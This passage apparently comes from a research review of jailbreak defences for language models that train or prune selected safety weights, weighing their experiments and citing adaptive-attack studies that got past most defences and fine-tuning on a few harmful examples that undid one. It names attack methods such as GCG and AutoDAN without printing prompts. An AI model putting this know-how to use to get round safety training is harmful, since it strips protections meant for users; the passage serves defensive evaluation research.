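Wang and colleagues also tested whether JPU needs to keep updating its attack prompts. They trained Llama 2 either with the updates or with a fixed collection, starting from one, two or all three groups of attacks. They show the results only in a graph. Attack success was lower with updating in every setting, even when the fixed collection included all three groups. The setting with one group is the most interesting because its starting attacks all disguised requests as code, so two of the three test methods, GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN-Turbo, were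 new to the model.

The researchers conclude that adding more fixed data isn't enough, but the experiment doesn't quite show this. Updating also creates extra prompts throughout training, while the fixed collection never grew beyond about 200. A fairer comparison would give both versions the same number of different prompts.

The choice of weights also mattered. When Wang and colleagues trained the same number of randomly chosen weights, attacks succeeded about as often as they did against the undefended model. This is the closest they come to causal evidence for the routes. It shows that the selected weights are good ones to train, but not that the original jailbreaks depended on them.

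### Attacks aimed at the finished defence

Wang and colleagues call MIX-JAIL dynamic, but they chose its prompts in advance. JPU's updating happens during training, and the defender decides how the prompts may vary. An attacker could choose other variations once the model is finished. The paper doesn't specify whether GCG and AutoDAN searched for new prompts against the JPU-trained models. Si and colleagues left a similar gap in their tests of the pruned Mistral.

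*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) argues that safety claims need adaptive testing to be credible, because other tests systematically overestimate robustness. The broadest evidence is in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), for which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 defences. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had mostly found success rates near zero. None of the 12 pruned weights, and the closest, circuit breakers, changes them by fine-tuning. The study is a good reason to distrust low attack success rates on fixed prompts, but it doesn't measure how well pruning would withstand adaptive attacks.

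Dashtbani and Dmitrienko switched off safety neurons in stages during training, then tested attackers who hold the defended model's weights. Pruning three times as many neurons as in the undefended model still produced few successful jailbreaks. Erasing the refusal direction also became much less effective, even though their defence was designed for attacks that prune neurons. They excluded attackers who fine-tune the model. This is a large exception for published weights, because fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples was enough to undo much of the effect of B-TAP.
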